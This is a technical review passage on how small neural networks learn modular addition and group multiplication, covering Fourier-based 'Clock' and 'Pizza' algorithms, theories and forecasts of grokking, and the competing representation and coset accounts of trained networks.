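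The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its coefficients for 42 and 52 are about 50% larger than the others, but if all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away, would total 2.59. That lead of 2.41 would make the right answer 11 times as probable as the best wrong one, and it is over 1,500 times the lead from one frequency. Using all 56 frequencies would give the right answer a total of 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, but it would take up more neurons and weights.

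Each of the other four runs used a different set of three or four frequencies. The starting weights may influence which frequencies a network ends up using. Nanda told AXRP that, before training, a direction in the embedding that ended up carrying a particular wave was already more aligned with that wave than expected by chance.

### Evidence from the weights and activations

Periodic activations alone are weak evidence, because other algorithms could also use waves. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the particular combinations of waves that their algorithm requires.

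At the output, a single 113-by-512 table of weights maps the neurons' activations almost directly to the logits. If the algorithm is right, this table should be made up of only ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each of the five frequencies. These patterns reproduce the table with an error below 0.55% of its overall size. The network multiplies each pattern by a weighted combination of the 512 neurons' activations. Under the algorithm, this combination should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) for the cosine patterns and of sin(w(a + b)) for the sine patterns.

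The measurements bear this out closely. At frequency 14, the combination of neurons that goes with cos(wc) came out as

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

plus smaller terms. The formula for the cosine of a sum requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and the measured ones differ by about 2%. For all ten directions, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance, meaning the variation in the value from one input pair to another. This is the most telling of the measurements, since a network that merely contained waves would have no reason to combine them in these proportions. The logits themselves fit too. There are about 1.4 million of them, one for every combination of a, b and c, and a sum of five cosines with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of their variance.

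Most neurons work at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with cosines, sines and their products at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation. These neurons also affect the output mainly at their own frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, contribute to the logits almost entirely through cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency. The network therefore runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel and adds up their results.

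The attention heads do part of the multiplying. A head can multiply because it scales what it copies by an amount that itself depends on the input. In this network, the share of each head's attention that goes from the equals sign to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)),

plus a smaller sine term, and nearly all the rest goes to b. With the sine term included, the formula explains 98 to 99% of the variance. If the head copies sin(wa) and sin(wb) in these proportions, the mixture includes α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)), and multiplying out the brackets gives, among other terms, −α sin(w(a + b)). Two heads form products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two copy the same information with opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel and they only amplify the waves.

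The products at the remaining three frequencies must therefore come from the MLP, whose non-linear function can also multiply. If a neuron squared its input, (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² would contain 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), and ReLU has a similar but less exact effect. Pearce and colleagues found periodic weights in a network without attention. It had a single layer of 24 neurons and added numbers modulo 67, and its weights had the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

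Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to test whether it depended on the parts the algorithm uses. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
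| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons' activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten predicted directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm. (The researchers later used two of these ablations as progress measures to follow the circuit during training.) The improvements suggest that the discarded parts were adding noise. They also mean that the algorithm adds slightly better than the network, so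 it is an idealised version of what the network computes, like the automata that Omlin and Giles extracted.

### What the account leaves approximate

The description does not cover the whole network. The formulas fit 79 of the neurons poorly, and 5% of the variance in the logits is unexplained. The researchers also ignored the skip connection, which carries information past the MLP. Removing it leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the loss almost four times as large, though the increase is small in absolute terms. When they substituted a straight line for the curved function that sets the attention, the loss fell slightly, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

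A more important gap is that the researchers did not derive their formulas for the MLP neurons from the weights and the ReLU function. They fitted the formulas to each neuron's activations over all the inputs. The ablations show that the neurons supply cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) and that the output relies on these waves, but they don't show exactly how the neurons produce them.

The evidence from other networks is strong but uneven. In the four other runs of the main set-up, the predicted terms explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in each direction, and the ablations gave similar results. The researchers also examined 21 networks trained with weight decay on other fractions of the data, with two layers, or with p = 53 or 109. A sum of cosines explained 84 to 99% of the variance in the logits of 20 of these networks, but only 64% in the other, which was trained on 80% of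 the pairs. The researchers concluded that all of these networks use some variation of the algorithm, but the poor fit in that one network gives little support for including it.

Networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, fitted the decoded algorithm less well. Their embeddings did not reduce to a few frequencies, and with light dropout the cosines explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits. The researchers suspected that these networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes, but they tested neither idea. A good fit at the output also does not rule out other ways of reaching the same cosines. Quanta Magazine describes later work at MIT in which some networks placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

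## From the recovered mechanism to an account of sudden generalisation, 2023 to 2026

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies their trained network used, they could go back through its training and see when it had started to use them. Test accuracy stayed low until it suddenly jumped, so they looked for progress measures, which change gradually during training and anticipate a sudden change in performance. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022 with a measure suggested by a theoretical proof, while Nanda and colleagues built theirs from the algorithm they had recovered.

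### Watching the circuit form

For their two main measures, they ablate the logits at earlier stages of training, much as they had done with the finished network. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. This loss falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to produce correct answers on its own.

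The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the five key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern across the inputs, so they should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, and removing five should barely affect them. The excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

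In the main network, the measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

So the algorithm was growing for about 8,000 steps while the network's answers to new pairs hardly improved. The logits are the sum of contributions from the algorithm and from memorisation, and on an unseen pair memorisation contributes only noise. Test accuracy jumped once weight decay had shrunk the memorising part enough for the algorithm's contribution to outweigh that noise. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which fits this explanation.

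Researchers previously had little reason to think anything useful was happening on the long plateau. Millidge suggested in 2022 that training might move at random among solutions that fit the data until it reached one that generalises. The progress measures count against this, because they show steady movement towards one solution.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* reran the experiment with 400 saved snapshots and found phases that were less clearly separated. The network ended up with four frequencies. The numbers formed a clean circle at one of them by step 4,100, but at the others only by steps 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. Test accuracy passed 90% at step 10,017. Together the four frequencies accounted for 12% of the embedding's variance at step 1,000, 54% when accuracy jumped and 92% at the end. The circuit again built up gradually, but much of it was still forming at the jump.

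### Circuit efficiency

The phases describe what happens without explaining why a network that already answers every training question should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that training continues to lower a total made up of two parts,

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for choosing among answers, and it keeps falling as the right answer's logit grows, even after every answer is right. Larger logits need larger weights, which the second part penalises. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one therefore lowers the total although the training answers stay the same.

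On this account, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. Generalisation was delayed when the correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When they made it less efficient than the other table, the test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay.

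The theory can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A memorising circuit must store every additional example, so it needs larger weights as the set grows, whereas a circuit that performs addition does not. There should therefore be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. To test how each circuit's weights depend on the amount of data, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of their logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. As the data grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, and the generalising networks did not.

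The theory led to two predictions that nobody had tested. One was that a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, because memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising. To test for this effect, called ungrokking, the researchers trained transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113 and then on subsets of various sizes. Below a threshold, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples. The theory also implies that the threshold shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, and the accuracy curves for different strengths nearly coincided.

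The other prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network with a training set near the critical size might make a late jump to middling accuracy because it ends up with a mixture of both circuits. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly did this, with one reaching 83%. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, and many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training.

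### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, objected that grokking can happen without weight decay. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to add modulo 23, using 90% of the pairs, plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. The network grokked while its weights grew, so an explanation that requires the weights to shrink cannot cover this case.

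Their own explanation concerns features. A network trains lazily when its output stays close to

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the random starting weights and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how the output responds to small changes in them. The response is fixed at the start, so training only finds new combinations of the features that the random weights happen to provide. That can be enough to fit the training data. If those features suit the task badly, the network generalises only later, when it leaves this regime and learns new ones, which the researchers call rich training.

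Kumar and colleagues control how lazy training is by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights change the output enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, reducing α to 0.15 eliminated the delay before generalisation. Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by starting with large weights, and Kumar and colleagues removed it by lowering α while keeping the same starting weights. Large starting weights may therefore delay generalisation by making training lazy.

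The transformer result shows that α controls the delay, but training still used weight decay, so the result doesn't rule out a role for weight decay there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. Their mathematical analysis covers a simpler task, fitting a quadratic function. They also acknowledge that grokking remains poorly understood with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight.

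### Rounding errors and runaway logits

Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in principle, but Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this failure to computer arithmetic. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number much below 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the right answer's logit is far enough ahead of the others, its computed probability therefore rounds to 1 and the loss to zero. The loss then provides no signal to raise that logit further. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

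Networks reach this point because, once every training answer is right, enlarging the weights lowers the loss. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c > 1 multiplies the logits by c^L. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the network becomes more confident. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates lined up closely with the direction that scales up the weights, especially in the last layer. They argue that this growth delays generalisation and that the collapse then stops learning.

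They intervened on each part of the explanation. To prevent the collapse, they replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows only linearly. With 40% of the pairs modulo 113 and no weight decay, a network that had been stuck at chance then grokked, again with growing weights. To prevent the growth, they removed from each gradient g, the change that training computes for the weights θ, the part that points along the weights:

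g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

With this change, networks generalised without first overfitting, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. The collapse comes earlier with smaller training sets because they are easier to memorise. This may be why the OpenAI team needed no weight decay, since they trained on half of a table where Nanda and colleagues used 30%.

The replacement for softmax changes the loss as well as the rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, isolated the effect of rounding by rewriting the calculation to avoid the error without changing the function. For addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected version raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% and made grokking faster. For a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version fell from 61% to 23% when it reached the limit of precision, while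 the corrected version kept improving, to 85%.

Rounding can evidently slow grokking or wreck it, but it isn't the source of the delay, because the networks still generalised late when Barron and colleagues removed the error. Weight decay also seems to do more than prevent rounding errors. With weight decay, the corrected version reached 100% on a² + b², although that experiment also used a different optimiser setting.

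### Where the explanations meet

Much of the disagreement concerns different parts of one process. Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, and Kumar and colleagues suggest it is because the circuit needs new features. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains part of the delay, and add that runaway logits explain why a network often can't leave that regime without help. They also explain why Kumar and colleagues needed no weight decay. Under a squared-error loss, logits that overshoot their target increase the loss, so they don't grow without limit. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines these ideas in a mathematical model. In this model, training moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the data towards one with learned features. Weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift.

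The accounts disagree mainly about weight decay. Varma and colleagues argue that it favours the more efficient circuit, which produces the same outputs with smaller weights, whereas Prieto and colleagues argue that its main role is to restrain useless growth in the weights and prevent numerical errors. The experiments in which the weights grew show that a network can grok without its weights shrinking overall. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their account did not fully explain grokking without weight decay, and they speculated that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect. But neither rival account obviously explains why a network that has learned good features should lose them when the training set shrinks. This loss, called ungrokking, is good evidence that efficiency matters when weight decay is present.

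Even so, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear. There may be no single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a solvable model in which starting weights, signal strength, regularisation and the amount of data jointly set the delay. It also warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. In its model, leftover irrelevant contributions can hold back test accuracy even when the useful feature is almost fully learned, much as in the cleanup phase.

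### What a memorising network already contains

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that the early solution that memorises and the later one that generalises overlap more than these accounts suggest. The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, trained with weight decay on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, with 15 random seeds. After training, most neurons' input weights followed square waves, which switch between two levels, rather than the smooth waves in Nanda and colleagues' embedding. Each of these neurons had one frequency, and the phase of its output weights (how far the wave is shifted) equalled the sum of the phases of its two sets of input weights.

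Swaroop then took snapshots of the networks from the moment training accuracy first reached 99%, used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's strongest frequency and three phases, and replaced the weights with perfect waves that had those values. The rebuilt networks averaged 85% on unseen pairs, while the originals scored 0% at this stage. In another experiment, Swaroop gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, and the networks never generalised, scoring 0.4% at the end of training. Rebuilding those final networks raised their score to 95.8%.

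The same procedure scored about 1 in 97, which is chance, when applied to random weights, so the frequencies and phases came from the networks. But the procedure also contributes to the result, because it gives every neuron a perfect wave of equal amplitude and sets the biases to zero. When Swaroop kept the amplitudes and biases the networks had learned, the rebuilt snapshots scored only between 37% and 63% across levels of label noise. The memorising networks contained much of the information the algorithm needs, but they weren't using it to produce right answers.

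This needn't contradict the three phases, because the restricted and excluded losses measure what affects the logits, and a pattern can exist in the weights before it affects the logits much. Swaroop's networks also had no attention, so the timing may differ. The reconstruction failed for networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and the phases in those networks follow a slightly different rule.

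### Changing the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues asked how far the training method determines the solution a network learns. They varied the learning rule, which covers both how a network computes a learning signal for each neuron and how an optimiser turns those signals into weight changes. Their main network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier algorithm, but the number of neurons that implemented it varied widely.

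They measured this number as

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. It equals 256 if all the neurons have equal weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154. When the researchers rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received one of the same size, the number rose to 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. A neuron that receives a weak signal can't hold out against weight decay, so its outgoing weights shrink until it has almost no effect. With ordinary training, nearly all the neurons were in use when the network had just memorised the data, and the circuit became concentrated during the delay before generalisation.

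The total size of the weights differed by only a few percent between the concentrated and the spread-out networks. Efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense can therefore help explain why the algorithm displaces memorisation, but it does little to predict how many neurons will run it. The size of the circuit an investigator finds depends partly on the optimiser. The concentrated network kept 90% accuracy after the researchers removed the weakest 62% of its neurons, compared with 20% for the spread-out one. It also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540. The spread-out network coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

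Some learning rules never produced grokking within 15,000 passes. These included feedback alignment, which computes the learning signal with fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight each network kept in directions that don't affect its training answers. The averages ranged from 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that grokked and from 26 to 135 for those that only memorised. This fits the idea that weight decay has to remove unneeded weight, although the measure did not predict which runs with the same rule would grok.

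### Description or forecast

Restricted and excluded loss cannot forecast grokking in a new network, because computing them requires the frequencies that the finished network will use. An earlier run doesn't supply these, because they can vary even when the settings, data and seed stay the same. 575-lab trained two networks this way, and tiny rounding differences in the hardware led one to use four frequencies and the other five. A half-trained network is also an unreliable guide, because one frequency grew until step 9,000 and then almost disappeared. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when grokking would happen.

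Other researchers have tried measures that don't depend on the algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how the loss varies around the current weights. On SCAN, a task of translating commands into sequences of actions, this measure spiked before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The spike came about halfway through the fastest runs and 2.6% of the way through the slowest. Only one other run didn't grok, which is too few to show how often the signal gives a false alarm. The formula fitted to the warning times also fails for slow runs. For a run of 115,000 steps, it predicts a warning about 140,000 steps before the jump, which is before training begins.

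*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks how evenly a network's representation is spread over different directions. Grokking followed when this measure reached a threshold that varied by less than 3% between seeds. A pilot run can therefore measure the threshold for a task, and a formula can then estimate when later runs will generalise. The method has to be recalibrated for each new task.

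*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a prediction for each run, made in advance, with an error range and a known rate of false alarms. It notes that one earlier method predicted only whether grokking would occur, and that another had no reported lead time or error rate for its warnings. Researchers can already use the batch size, the context length and statistics of the text to predict when induction heads will form, but the prediction is the same for every run with those settings. The paper's forecaster for grokking uses the weight norm and the timing of changes in the representation, both drawn from earlier studies of how grokking happens. A more general indicator, which needed no labels, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

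## Different networks, different algorithms for the same task, 2023 to 2025

In the transformers that Nanda and colleagues decoded, the attention heads do some of the multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a network learns when its attention can't multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention was fixed to take equal amounts from the two numbers, so it could only add them. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles, but they combined the points for the two inputs differently. The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues called the other network's algorithm the Pizza.

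### Adding the two points

For each frequency w, the Pizza has four steps:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as in the Clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is
   cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).
3. The MLP doubles the angle w(a + b)/2, which gives cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), both multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.
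4. The output weights compare the result with each candidate c, as in the Clock. The logit is
   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

The third step needs no multiplication because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained network used a more complicated version of the same trick.

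The drawback is the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. In the earlier example with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the factor is 0.22 at k = 1, 0.90 at k = 2 and 0.62 at k = 3. At k = 1 alone, it shrinks the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.38 to 0.08. With all three frequencies combined, the right answer scores 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.22. The network still answers correctly, but the right answer leads by 1.52, compared with the 3.5 it would lead by in the Clock.

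If two points lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, so that frequency provides no information about the sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have the same midpoint although their sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, so the network needs other frequencies at which those numbers are closer together.

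### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses can differ. The average similarity was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention.

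Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

The researchers also removed all but a few of the circles from the embeddings. With one circle left, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed at particular values of a − b, as the theory predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%. When one circle remained, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

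To see how the architecture determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues replaced each table of attention values M with

αM + (1 − α)J,

where J contains only ones. At α = 1 the attention is ordinary, and at α = 0 it is constant. As α increased, the trained networks changed from Pizzas to Clocks over a fairly narrow range. Wider networks needed a higher α to become Clocks. The researchers' explanation is that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, which still scales everything it copies by a single number.

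This two-way division leaves out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and for networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6 to 12%. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study.

### Groups, representations and cosets

Other researchers asked whether the Clock was one case of a broader algorithm. The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with another, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and (xy)z always equals x(yz). The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, called S₃, where xy means applying y first and then x. Unlike in addition, the order matters in S₃. Swapping the first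 two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse order.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If the three objects that S₃ rearranges sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Another representation of S₃ assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both are irreducible, which means they do not split into smaller representations. In modular addition, each frequency w gives an irreducible representation, in which the number n corresponds to a rotation by the angle wn.

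A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets divide the whole group into parts of equal size. In S₃, the two rearrangements that leave the third object in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are three pairs of rearrangements, grouped by where they move the third object. Multiplying on the other side gives cosets grouped by which object moves into third place.

### Reading the networks through representations

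Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with an algorithm they called group composition via representations. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the logit

tr( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ),

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle representation, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

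The main evidence came from a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two representations, the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for almost all of its embeddings. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activations carrying the standard representation's ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts carrying ρ(a) and ρ(b) did no harm.

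But ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) each explained almost 40%. The ablation shows that the network needs the part that matches the matrix product, but not whether the neurons produce it by multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues used this account to distinguish two versions of universality. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow common principles, but the particular features and circuits vary somewhat arbitrarily. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and all of the networks fitted the representation algorithm. But across 50 seeds on S₅, the networks differed in how many representations they learned and which ones, which is evidence for weak universality and against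 strong universality.

S₅ has a second four-dimensional representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of the permutation. Networks learned it less often than the standard one, which puzzled the researchers because the second representation should give better performance for the same size of weights.

### Reading similar networks through cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture but came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Before ReLU, each neuron adds a contribution from the first input to one from the second. They found that these contributions took only a few distinct values, and that each was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. To measure this, they divided the sum of the variances within each coset by the variance over the whole group. The ratio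 was below 10⁻⁶ for the vast majority of neurons.

A small version of such a neuron for S₃ could check whether xy moves the first object to third place. The rearrangement y first puts the object in some place m, so x must then move whatever is in place m to third place. Suppose y contributes −2, 0 or 2 when it puts the first object in place 1, 2 or 3, and x contributes 2, 0 or −2 when the object it moves to third place comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The total is zero exactly when the places match, which is when xy belongs to the coset of rearrangements that move the first object to third place. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so other neurons with opposite signs have to detect those cases. For S₅, 25 checks of this kind are enough to identify the answer.

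Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the networks. They predicted that replacing ReLU with absolute values would improve performance by preserving the negative totals. The replacement lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets had no effect on accuracy.

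They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied the matrices of any representation except the sign. They explained the logits' resemblance to traces by arguing that the networks count how many cosets ab and c share. In the S₃ example, this count is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place. It is 3 for the right answer and 1 or 0 for the wrong ones. The triangle representation's traces are 2, 0 and −1, which are these counts minus one. The standard representation of S₅ has the same property, so for these representations the pattern of the logits fits both accounts equally well.

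### What the reconciliation explained

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. For S₃, take the three arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Every matrix of the triangle representation moves these arrows onto one another. In the proposed circuit, each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows b and b′, and all the neurons share one further vector v. The logit for a candidate z is

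−Σ [ b · ρ(z)b′ ] ReLU[ v · ( ρ(x⁻¹)b − ρ(y)b′ ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of arrows and the dot multiplies two vectors to give a single number.

The input to the ReLU works like the coset neuron above. The matrix ρ(x⁻¹) turns b into one of the three arrows. x's contribution depends only on which arrow results, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as the representation account requires. When the two arrows are the same, they cancel and the neuron outputs zero. When they differ and the neuron is active, it raises the logit for the right answer. For wrong answers, some of the active neurons lower the logit.

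Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier groups described individual neurons correctly but did not explain precisely how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the contributions take the values they do, or what determines the output weights. In the new account, v and the arrows determine these values. The account also explains why the standard representation is more common than its sign-changed counterpart. The standard representation needs at least 5 arrows and 25 neurons, whereas its counterpart needs at least 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

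Their account fitted only about half of the 100 networks they trained on S₅. They tested it by trying to turn it into a proof of each network's accuracy. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. They also found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the proposed structure. In some, the vector v varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Yet every network they examined showed both the representation pattern and the coset pattern, so finding these patterns is not enough to establish which algorithm a network uses.

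The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues treat this failure as only weak evidence against the account, because turning an informal account into a proof requires choices that may lose information. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have used the coset algorithm, and got similar results. The interventions therefore support the coset account less than they first appeared to.

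### A common abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* applies the idea of cosets to the Clock and the Pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones. For example, a number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. If those remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and 8 is the only number in both cosets.

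This method can't be used directly when p is prime, because p has no smaller factors to use. But a neuron tuned to one frequency does something similar. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point of the circle, so the neuron responds only to the remainder modulo 6. With a modulus of 67, numbers that differ by 6 land side by side, and the neuron responds to a run of such numbers, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different run of possible answers, and the correct answer belongs to all of them. The paper proposes that Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs all carry out this approximate version of the theorem.

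It also estimates how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random from those available for modulus n, and all count equally. With probability at least q, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > [ 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q) ] / [ ln(π/δ) − 1 ].

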